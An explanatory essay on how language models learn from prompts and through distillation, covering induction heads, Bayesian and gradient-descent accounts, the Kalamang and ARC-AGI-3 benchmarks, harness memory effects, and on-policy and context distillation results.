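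In the first lines of the example, early heads can attach to every number a record of its position, so the first 5 is marked as coming right after the symbol. The 5 after the arrow matches that earlier 5 and copies its record, which marks it as a copy of the second number. In a later layer, the final arrow's query matches the tokens right after the earlier arrows. Suppose those three tokens each score 5 and the other 25 tokens in the prompt score 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the three tokens get about 95 percent of the weight. All three are marked as copies of the second number, so the final arrow now carries that mark too. Another head uses the mark to find the second number in the last line, and the model writes 7. The same steps then produce the 3.

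Real networks spread this work over many heads, and it is seldom so tidy. But *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) identifies heads that do the central step, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. The BabyLM models, which couldn't reliably learn from prompts, probably had too little training text to develop such heads.

Some rules are too hard to find in one pass through the network. In the first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answer immediately were still poor at it in March 2026, and progress began when developers trained models to reason before answering. A model's reasoning becomes part of its input, so the model can write down a guess, check it against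 the examples, and try another.

### How slow training produces a fast learner

A language model learns these steps through gradient descent because pretraining text is full of passages whose beginning shows how the rest will go, such as tables, glossaries and lists of exercises. A network that quickly picks up the pattern of a passage will predict the rest of it better. Researchers call this meta-learning. In the outer loop, training slowly changes the weights over a great many tasks, and in the inner loop, the trained network learns one new task with its weights fixed.

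Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’*, studied both loops in networks small enough to analyse. One task was linear regression, in which a hidden table of coefficients turns input numbers into output numbers, with a little noise. Suppose the hidden rule is y₁ = 3x₁ and y₂ = 0.3x₂. An ordinary deep network trained on this one rule by gradient descent learns strong effects before weak ones. Learning time is inversely proportional to the strength of the effect, so the network takes about ten times as long to learn the 0.3 as the 3.

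A learner that already knows the rule has this form can do much better. Two examples give it four equations for the four possible coefficients, so it can find the strong and weak effects together, with a little error from noise. Rabinowitz trained a network with a running memory on many regression problems and then gave it new ones. It learned almost all the structure of each problem at once, as an ideal Bayesian learner would. The same was true of curve fitting and of a task of choosing between options for rewards. Gradient descent can therefore produce a learner that needs far fewer examples than gradient descent itself and learns things in a different order.

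However, these networks learned quickly only on problems like those in their outer training, while the slow networks could have learned almost anything. The practical value of meta-learning therefore depends on the range of tasks the outer loop can cover.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. One such task was to produce an object by bringing two others together according to hidden rules. AdA had several trials at each task, so it could try a combination, remember what happened, and use the result in the next trial. On new tasks, with its weights fixed, it improved over a few trials about as quickly as human players did. However, AdA had practised for billions of steps in the same kind of world, while the people had only their general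 experience to draw on.

### Bayesian inference or gradient descent?

There are two main accounts of what a language model computes when it learns from a prompt. Xie and colleagues (2021) set out the first in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Pretraining text comes from many sources with different regularities, so a model that predicts well has to infer from the text so far which regularities apply. The examples in a prompt narrow down the possibilities.

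In the invented notation, for instance, a model might start with a probability of 0.4 that the symbol puts the larger number first, 0.4 that it puts the smaller number first, and 0.2 that it swaps them. The first line, "2 ◇ 5 → 5, 2", rules out "smaller first" and raises the probability of swapping to one third. The second, "8 ◇ 1 → 1, 8", rules out "larger first", so only swapping remains. The claim is only that the network makes predictions as if it stored these probabilities, whether or not it does.

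In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues gave models prompts with examples of classification, such as reviews labelled positive or negative, but replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy usually fell only slightly. The examples apparently helped mostly by showing what kind of task it was and which answers were possible, and the model then used a skill it already had. Models can also learn an invented ranking of chess players from a prompt, but they can't learn it this way, because the ranking is only in the prompt.

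The second account is that attention carries out gradient descent inside the network. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that this is possible for linear regression. Take the examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and suppose that the rule has the form y = wx. If w starts at 0, one step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors gives

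w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ = η × (2 + 8 + 18) = 28η

where η is the size of the step. The prediction for a new input x is therefore η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx). An attention head without the exponential computes Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q). If the values hold the yᵢ, the keys hold the xᵢ, and the query holds ηx, the two formulas are the same. With a step of 1/14, w becomes 2, and the prediction for an input of 4 is 8. Small networks trained on regression problems ended up making nearly the same predictions as this calculation, and deeper ones behaved as though they took several steps.

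The proof shows that attention can carry out gradient descent, but there is fairly strong evidence that language models don't learn from prompts this way. The construction needs a simplified form of attention and inputs arranged as pairs of numbers. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared in-context learning in a Llama model with actual gradient descent on the same examples, and found that the two changed the model's answers in different ways. For example, the order of the examples affects in-context learning but makes no difference to gradient descent on all of them in one batch. Even on linear regression, Fu and colleagues found that the error fell faster from layer to layer than it would with gradient descent. The rate was closer to that of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error.

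Rabinowitz's result suggests the same for a different type of network. Plain gradient descent would have learned strong effects first, but the trained learners didn't. The Bayesian account describes well-trained learners better, at least on tasks that resemble their training, but it doesn't specify what calculation produces the result.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

If learning from a prompt were much the same as gradient descent on the weights, the two should generalise in similar ways. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and fine-tuning*. They made up facts about things with nonsense names, so no model could have learned them in pretraining. They either finetuned a model on the facts or put the whole training set in its prompt.

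Models given the facts in the prompt were usually much better than finetuned models at reversing a comparison, such as judging that B is smaller than A after reading that A is larger than B. They were also better at simple chains of reasoning. Finetuned models could handle reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

The way attention works helps explain why models draw conclusions more readily from facts in the prompt than from facts learned through finetuning. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can combine them as it reads the question. Finetuning changes the weights for one batch of facts at a time, and the model no longer has the text when it gets the questions. If a model has to draw conclusions from new material, it is therefore usually better to put the material in the prompt, provided it fits.

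### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Few experiments have given a person and a model the same material to learn from. The best known used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) uses a grammar of about 500 pages, a list of about 2,000 words, and roughly 400 sentences with translations. One person learned Kalamang from these materials to provide a human score.

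"A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book" compared how well a person and language models could translate between English and Kalamang using the same learning materials. It scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters they shared with a reference translation. The person scored 51.6 when translating into English and 57.0 into Kalamang. The best model at the time scored 44.7 and 45.8.

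In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model the entire grammar in the prompt. The company reported that Gemini translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person who had learned from the same materials. The person was still better at translating from Kalamang into English. A single learner is a weak benchmark, but the comparison is a fair test of learning a new task, because the person and the model had the same new data and both already knew English well.

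In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested the book's explanations of grammar separately from its translated example sentences. Nearly all the improvement in translation came from the sentences. A small translation model finetuned on the same sentences did about as well as the long prompt. Results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. The explanations did help with questions about grammar itself, such as which of two sentences is correct.

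The models had therefore learned Kalamang from examples. They had fairly few, so the result is still some evidence of sample efficiency, but it is poor evidence that they can learn a language from an explanation. Explanations are one of the main ways people get by with less data, since a single sentence about where the verb goes can replace dozens of examples.

### Scoring new games against people

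Translation tests are hard to interpret because a model has already learned many other languages. The ARC-AGI-3 test uses no language. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, hoped it would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keyboard keys or select a cell, and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys, but kept basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and other agents. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. A program making random moves should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

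Each level is scored against a human baseline h, the upper median number of actions among first-time players who finished it (the third-best of four or five, for example). An AI that finishes the level in *a* actions scores (h/a)², and an unfinished level scores 0. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent which needs twice as many actions as the baseline keeps 25 percent of the credit. With ten times as many, it would keep 1 percent.

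A level completed in few enough actions can score up to 115 percent. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies this limit before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132 percent. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, applies the limit after squaring, so taking about 7 percent fewer actions than the baseline is enough for the maximum score.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5. Suppose an agent equals the baseline on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the third and four times as many on the fourth, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

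(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 27 percent

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on easy levels doesn't make up for failing the hard ones. The final score is the average over all games.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. It paid them for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, regardless of how many actions they took. Ten people tried each game, and it could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation reports that people can solve 100 percent of the games in this sense. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), however, OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored only 48 percent on the 25 public games.

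Commercial models have improved very quickly on the 55 games that the foundation keeps hidden for testing them:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Memory between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider's own |

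### What the two harnesses mean

The last two scores come from the same model playing the same games with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model and the model's action back to the game. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into summaries, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

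In July, OpenAI had described the effect of losing this memory. Its staff examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that holds at most 42 screens, while one level in a public game takes about 50 actions. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the text it produced to a sixth of the earlier amount.

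OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own tests of Astra support its explanation:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory preserved, Astra scored almost 97 percent even with extra reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than the same model scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Without that memory, more reasoning helped a lot, probably because the model had to reconstruct what it had already worked out, though it did worse with low effort than with none.

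Astra's 62.7 percent is the right score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, since both came from the Standard harness. Using the 99.9 percent in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, would make the improvement look larger than it was. The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts between moves. A person who had to rely on a few notes each time would probably need many more actions too.

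On that comparison, Astra is at least as efficient as people. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models that solved a game to still need much more exploration. Battleday and colleagues' invented text games showed the same pattern, though with less success overall.

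The 62.7 percent score doesn't necessarily mean much slower learning either. An agent would get that score if it finished every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline, or if it played at human speed but failed some late levels. The score is also higher than OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent for the average tester, even though the hidden games are harder than the public ones.

The specialised harnesses that researchers built before the release are less convincing. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation took this as evidence that a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of particular games, and it doesn't accept results from such harnesses on its official leaderboard. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, manages memory and contains no strategies for the games.

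Action counts also leave out the cost of reasoning between moves. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, and successful attempts took a median of eight minutes. The games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. In that setting, a leading model can learn a new task from as little experience as a person. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that the games are not open-ended like the real world.

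### Learning from long documents

Most work involves learning from more material than a puzzle game provides. CL-bench (2026) tests whether models can learn from long documents written or adapted by experts, such as the rules of an invented legal system, the manual for an unfamiliar product, or a set of experimental data. The answers depend on information that the model shouldn't have seen in pretraining. The benchmark has 500 of these contexts and 1,899 tasks.

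Ten leading models solved only 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. These models date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

The scoring is also strict. Experts wrote 31,607 requirements for the tasks, or about 17 per task, and a model solves a task only if it meets all of that task's requirements. If a model met each requirement independently 92 percent of the time, it would still solve only about a quarter of the tasks. A model can therefore learn from the documents and still score low. The strict standard is reasonable for many jobs, though, because someone who follows 16 of a company's 17 rules may still have to do the work again.

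Models make some mistakes because they use long prompts less reliably than short ones. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the prompt. Newer models handle long prompts much better, but OpenAI still says that a fuller prompt can slightly impair performance. Every model also has a maximum prompt length, called its context window. Gemini 1.5's was large enough for a whole grammar book, but a profession's worth of books, emails and past projects won't fit.

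Long prompts also take a lot of computation. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so n tokens need about n²/2 comparisons in each head, and a prompt ten times as long needs about 100 times as many. If a company had 1,000 questions about a 200,000-token manual, a model that reread the manual for each question would process 200 million tokens. Developers can avoid much of this computation by storing the keys and values for text that many prompts share, but every new token still has to attend to the stored ones.

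The largest difference from human learning is that a model doesn't retain what it learns from a prompt after the session ends. A new employee who learns a company's accounting system in January still knows it in June, while a model needs the manual again in every session. GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with the puzzle games was an extreme case, because after every move it lost most of what it had worked out. Summaries and saved notes help, as Astra's results show, but they have to fit into the next prompt, and the model loses anything they leave out. Developers can also train a model to keep what it learned from a prompt in its weights, which is a form of distillation.

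### Should the pretraining data count?

In-context learning can close the gap with people only if the model's pretraining data isn't counted. In a Hacker News discussion of Patel's *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), the commenter orbital-decay argued for excluding that data and comparing a person learning a programming language with a model learning one from its prompt. The commenter added that people also rely on an enormous amount of earlier learning that isn't counted in their own lifetime totals. A student can learn new mathematics quickly only because generations of mathematicians worked out the ideas and how to express them, and a prehistoric person with the same brain would find it much harder.

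This is a good argument for the new-task comparison, which also leaves out the person's childhood and schooling. It doesn't help in the lifetime comparison, because the mathematicians' work reached the student through a limited number of lessons and books, and the model has read far more of the same culture's writing. A good textbook improves the data, but it is available to both learners.

One compromise would be to divide the pretraining data among all the tasks the model later learns. If a model trained on 15 trillion tokens learned a million tasks from prompts, each task's share would be 15 million tokens, much more than a grammar book contains. With a billion tasks, the share would be 15,000 tokens. A developer could reasonably divide the cost of training this way, since one trained model serves millions of people. But the share is a poor measure of how well the model learns, because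 it would shrink as customers brought new tasks, even if the model never improved.

A better objection to leaving out the pretraining data is that the model may already have trained on the supposedly new task, or on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with its first two tests. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), though neither the code nor the name of the test was in its prompt. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the successful solutions. Such a model needs few examples because it has already practised the task. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are meant to differ from the public ones, but a company could still gain an advantage by training on enough invented games of the same general type.

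People practise too, and most of the foundation's testers had presumably played video games before. The important difference is how far each learner's earlier experience carries over. Rabinowitz's networks learned very quickly within one family of problems but were useless outside it. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that today's reasoning models still depend on knowledge of a subject in a way that human reasoning doesn't. That seems too strong, given how much new mathematics depends on old mathematics. Still, researchers could test how far experience carries over by giving people and models a series of tasks that are less and less like anything in the training data. If the models' need for examples rises much faster than people's, the models learn familiar kinds of task quickly largely because their training covered similar ones, and Patel is right that each really new skill will take a lot of data.

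## Distillation from a teacher model or from the prompt

Distillation trains a student model to respond like a teacher model that already has the relevant knowledge or has it in its prompt. This can pass skills from one model to another, or let a model retain what it learned from a prompt after the session ends. The student may need very little new data, although the teacher may have needed a great deal.

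### What a teacher's probabilities add

Suppose a student model is learning from the sentence "She poured the milk into a cup", and the last word could only be "cup", "bowl" or "shoe". The text shows that the word was "cup". A good teacher model gives "cup" a probability of 60 percent, "bowl" 39 percent and "shoe" 1 percent.

Now take two students. The first gives the same probabilities as the teacher. The second also gives "cup" 60 percent, but "bowl" only 1 percent and "shoe" 39 percent. Ordinary training can't tell them apart, because both have a loss of −log 0.6, or 0.51. Distillation uses all three probabilities:

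loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's. The first student's loss is 0.72 and the second's is 2.11, so gradient descent immediately starts moving the second student's probability from "shoe" to "bowl". The student could learn this from ordinary text too, but estimating the 39 percent to within about 5 points would take nearly 100 such sentences.

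Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called these probabilities soft targets. A well-trained teacher is often so confident that its other probabilities hardly affect the loss. They therefore divided the network's scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 99, 0.99 and 0.01 percent become about 90, 9 and 0.9 percent. When the correct answers are also available, the loss has a second term:

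loss = −T² Σ pᵢ log qᵢ − w log q_correct

The first term uses softened probabilities for both networks, and the second uses the student's ordinary ones. The weight w is usually small. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients that softening produces.

In a speech recognition test, a network trained on all 2,000 hours of recordings classified 58.9 percent of moments of sound correctly. The same kind of network trained on 3 percent of the data reached 44.5 percent with ordinary labels and 57.0 percent with soft targets. But the soft targets came from a teacher that had trained on all 2,000 hours.

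Soft targets can teach a student to recognise a class that is missing from its training examples. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits they used to train a student. The student then answered "3" too rarely, but after they adjusted a single number to correct this, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. They chose the adjustment to suit the test, so the figure is slightly inflated.

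### Rewards, demonstrations and distributions

The kind of feedback a student model gets limits how much it can learn from one example. For a 500-token solution, a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information, and about 0.3 bits on average if the student passes one time in 20.

A demonstration gives the student the next token at each of the 500 positions. If the student is as uncertain about each token as about an even choice among four, it gets 2 bits per token, or 1,000 bits in total. Many of those bits concern incidental wording, so the demonstration isn't necessarily thousands of times more useful than the reward.

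A teacher's distributions give a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each of the 500 positions. How much this adds depends on how much the teacher and the student disagree. Where several continuations are reasonable, as with the milk, the student can learn as much from one distribution as from many demonstrations, but a distribution adds almost nothing where only one continuation is reasonable.

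Demonstrations and distributions computed on the teacher's text also share a weakness, because the student practises only in situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a point its training didn't cover, and further mistakes become more likely. Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the student practise on its own attempts.

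### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation combines practice on the student's own attempts with detailed feedback from a teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes a simple version. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. The penalty for a token is

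log q − log p

where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. If the student gave a token 50 percent and the teacher would have given it 5 percent, the penalty is log 10, or 2.3. If they agree, it is zero. The average penalty over the student's attempts is called the reverse KL divergence. This version uses only the probability of the chosen token, not the teacher's full distribution.

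In one example, a student model was asked how many whole ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities heavily penalised the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from that reasoning. A pass-or-fail reward would have shown only that the answer was wrong.

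On-policy distillation can take much less computing time than reinforcement learning. The developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, tried both methods on a model that scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours (hours on one graphics processor). On-policy distillation from a larger model raised it from the same starting point to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia used on-policy distillation with more than ten specialised teachers for its model Nemotron 3 Ultra.

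Thinking Machines Lab raised a similar model's score on the same competition from 60 to 70 percent with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that finetuning on solutions written by a teacher would have taken about 1.6 million more prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lab made that estimate by extending a trend well beyond the 400,000 prompts it had used.

For a more direct comparison, the lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, using 50 to 100 times less computation. This saving is available only after one model has learned the skill, because the first model had to find a good way of solving the problems before it could teach the copy.

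The lab also had a student make 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the student's competition score came close to the teacher's. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with one problem, but here a teacher assessed every token of every attempt, so the student got far more outside information than one problem and its answer contain.

### When the teacher is the same model

In context distillation, the teacher is the model with a document or some examples in its prompt, and the student is the same model without them. Training reduces the difference between

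P(next token | document, question, answer so far)

and

P(next token | question, answer so far)

Suppose a company gives its staff 23 days of leave. Asked how many days they get, the model might give "23" a probability of 98 percent with the policy in its prompt and only 2 percent without it. Training raises the second probability towards the first, and nobody has to write or check an answer.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) points out that distillation usually improves a student only if the teacher is stronger. In context distillation, the teacher is stronger only because its prompt contains extra information, such as a document, a worked solution, or an error message from a program the student wrote.

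### Storing documents in a model

Finetuning a model on a document's text is the obvious way to store the document, but it works badly when there is little text. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens, and the model then did worse on questions about them than before. In later experiments by other teams, models memorised a text almost perfectly but couldn't answer varied questions about it.

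Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each book, then write about how pairs and groups of three were related, so that the model would see each fact in many forms. This turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, and training on them raised the model's accuracy on four-choice questions from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. That increase is 80 percent of the gain from letting the original model look up passages. Plain paraphrases helped much less.

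They suggest that the generated text helps by stating connections the books leave implicit. If one page connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model that memorises both pages may still fail to relate A to C, but the generated text can state that relation. The gains should therefore stop once the generated text includes everything that follows from the books. GPT-4 answered 51.3 percent of the questions without the books, so some of the improvement may have come from its own knowledge.

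In *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025), a model generates question-and-answer conversations about short pieces of a text, so the method needs no stronger model. Context distillation then trains a small set of keys and values, the numbers that attention would normally compute from the full text, while the model's weights stay fixed. The source texts were 100,000 to 484,000 tokens long. Each training step used 64 new conversations of up to 1,024 tokens, so eight steps could use more generated text than the longest source contains.

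The resulting "cartridge" did as well as putting the full text in the prompt and used 38.6 times less memory on average. The longest source was a Kalamang textbook, nearly four times as long as the model's context window. With the cartridge, the model translated 11 points better than with as much of the textbook as would fit. Soft targets were important to this result, since on the same generated conversations distillation scored 33.5 for translation and ordinary next-token training scored 24.9. Making a good cartridge took about half an hour on eight H100 processors, far more computation than reading the text once, so it is worthwhile only if people ask many questions about the same text.

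Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write better training data for itself. Their method, SEAL, has the model list the implications of a passage, then finetunes the model on that list. If the model then answers questions about the passage more accurately, reinforcement learning makes similar lists more likely. Accuracy without the passage in the prompt rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent, slightly more than with data written by GPT-4.1.

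SEAL also chose training settings for puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test. It solved them in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 percent), compared with 20 percent before the reinforcement learning. But those 40 attempts covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a small model could solve them with the right settings. SEAL needs practice passages with questions and known answers, and these count as data too.

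*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) combined context distillation with practice on the student's own attempts. The experiment used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which the model couldn't have seen in pretraining, and a set of questions and answers about five times as long. The distilled model got every detail right on 89 percent of new questions, compared with 80 percent after finetuning on the same questions and answers and 9 percent after training on the articles alone.

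The difference was larger on questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025. The distilled model got 98 percent of these right, compared with 80 percent for ordinary finetuning. This is encouraging, given that the finetuned models in Han and McClelland's experiment learned statements but couldn't combine them.

### What the models lost

When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18 to 43 percent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 45 percent. Mixing general conversation into the training data, then using the original model as a teacher for instruction following, brought the two scores to 41 and 83 percent.

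Cartridges avoid most of this loss because they don't change the model's weights. As the cartridge grew to about a gigabyte, the model's score on the MMLU exam questions fell only from 54.7 to 54.3 percent, while a LoRA correction of similar size lowered it to 45.3 percent. But the cartridge is a separate file that has to be loaded for every session that needs its knowledge.

Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in a row. With ordinary finetuning, each skill faded once training on the next began, but with self-distillation the model kept all three. They didn't test whether it would keep hundreds of skills, as an employee has to. Their method used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary finetuning, and the student sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

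*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that after a model has absorbed a prompt through distillation, showing it the same prompt again often lowers its performance, even on questions it can answer without the prompt. Training the model to give the same answers with or without the prompt reduced the harm in 12 of 14 tests. People don't usually do worse at a subject with the textbook open, so these models don't seem to have learned the material quite as a person would.

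### Facts a student can't guess

Practising on its own attempts may be the wrong way for a student to learn facts. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions about 20 research papers, one paper at a time. Each paper had up to about 9,000 tokens. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how well the words matched the correct ones:

| Method | Score |
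|---|---|
| No training, no paper | 0.148 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.390 |
| Distillation on answers written by the teacher | 0.442 |
| Ordinary finetuning on the teacher's answers | 0.485 |
| Their adaptive method | 0.558 |
| Paper in the prompt | 0.764 |

They found two reasons for the poor on-policy result. The first is the reverse KL divergence, which gives little weight to tokens the student assigns low probability, such as those stating a fact found only in the document. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the right one 99 percent while the student gives it 0.1 percent. Reverse KL pushes the student's score for that token up with a strength of about 0.011. Forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, pushes with a strength of 0.989, or 86 times as hard.

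The second reason is that one wrong guess makes the rest of the attempt less useful for training. Suppose the answer is the code ABCD and the student starts with X. The teacher can then show what should follow X, but the student gets no practice at continuing from A, AB or ABC, so it has to get A right before it can start to learn B. In tests with random codes, students trained on their own attempts failed on codes longer than a few dozen tokens, even with forward KL, while students trained on the correct codes learned them at almost any length.

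The adaptive method uses the teacher's help only where it is needed. At each token, it computes

g = 1 − exp(−κ/τ)

where κ is the forward KL divergence between teacher and student, and τ is a fixed setting. When the two agree, g is near 0 and training is on-policy. When they strongly disagree, g is near 1, so the next token comes mostly from the teacher and the loss is mostly forward KL. This recovered about two thirds of the benefit of having the paper in the prompt.

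Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy training worked better than training on the teacher's answers, which seems to contradict these results. But they compared the two methods on choosing the right software tool, a skill at which the model already succeeded 42 percent of the time. A student can learn from its own attempts when some of them succeed, but not when it has to produce an unfamiliar name. For their disaster articles, they also used forward KL because they found it worked best in practice, and this would have removed the larger of the two problems.

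### Does the teacher's data count?

Distillation can greatly reduce the number of examples a student needs, but not the number needed to train the teacher. Hinton's student network could train on 3 percent of the recordings only because another network had already trained on all of them. The first model to learn a skill has to be trained without distillation.

A student model's data total can reasonably leave out the teacher's training data, just as we don't count a teacher's years of study in a pupil's total, but it should include everything the teacher passes on. In the speech test, the student got a distribution over 14,000 classes for each of about 20 million examples, or 280 billion numbers. Most of these were close to zero, but together they still gave the student far more detail than a human teacher can give a pupil.

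The objection is weaker when the teacher is the model itself reading a document. In Shenfeld's experiment, the new outside information was about 200,000 tokens of articles, which were also the source of the questions and answers. A person would need about ten hours to read them and would probably forget many of the details. Nobody has given people the same test, but a model may now need no more new text than a person to store facts from documents. It uses a great deal of computation to do so.

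This applies only to the new-task comparison, because the teacher relies on its pretraining to make sense of the articles, and that pretraining still counts in a lifetime comparison. The 3-billion-parameter version of Shenfeld's model learned less from self-distillation than from ordinary finetuning, because it was too poor at using examples in its prompt to be a good teacher. With self-distillation, the 7-billion version scored 4 points higher than with finetuning, and the 14-billion version scored 7 points higher.

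Self-distillation also can't take a student far beyond what the teacher can do with its prompt. The best model on CL-bench failed most of the tasks even with the documents in its prompt, and moving those documents into the weights wouldn't fix that. Distillation can make a skill permanent if a good manual is enough for the model to do the work. Otherwise the model has no skill to distil, and developers still need the expert demonstrations and rewards that Patel describes.

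### Catching up by copying

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses distillation to argue that progress in AI comes mostly from data rather than better methods. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones. A trailing company can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface (API), he says, but it can't extract the leader's training settings and design improvements that way. If those were the main source of progress, catching up would be harder than it is.

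He is right that answers are easy to collect, but methods also spread when engineers change jobs and companies publish their results. Thinking Machines Lab reproduced Qwen3's distillation recipe from a public report, then published its own version with code. A four-month lag is consistent with competitors copying data, methods or both.

Public interfaces also limit distillation, because on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's own tokens, and many companies provide only the text of an answer and hide the reasoning behind it. Training on such answers can make a model worse. When Shenfeld and colleagues finetuned a reasoning model on medical answers without the reasoning, its accuracy fell from 31.2 to 23.5 percent. Self-distillation with the same answers raised it to 43.7 percent.

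Thinking Machines Lab cites 2023 research in which student models learned a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. It also considers pretraining very difficult to distil. A company that catches up has therefore probably done its own pretraining and copied mostly the training that comes after it.

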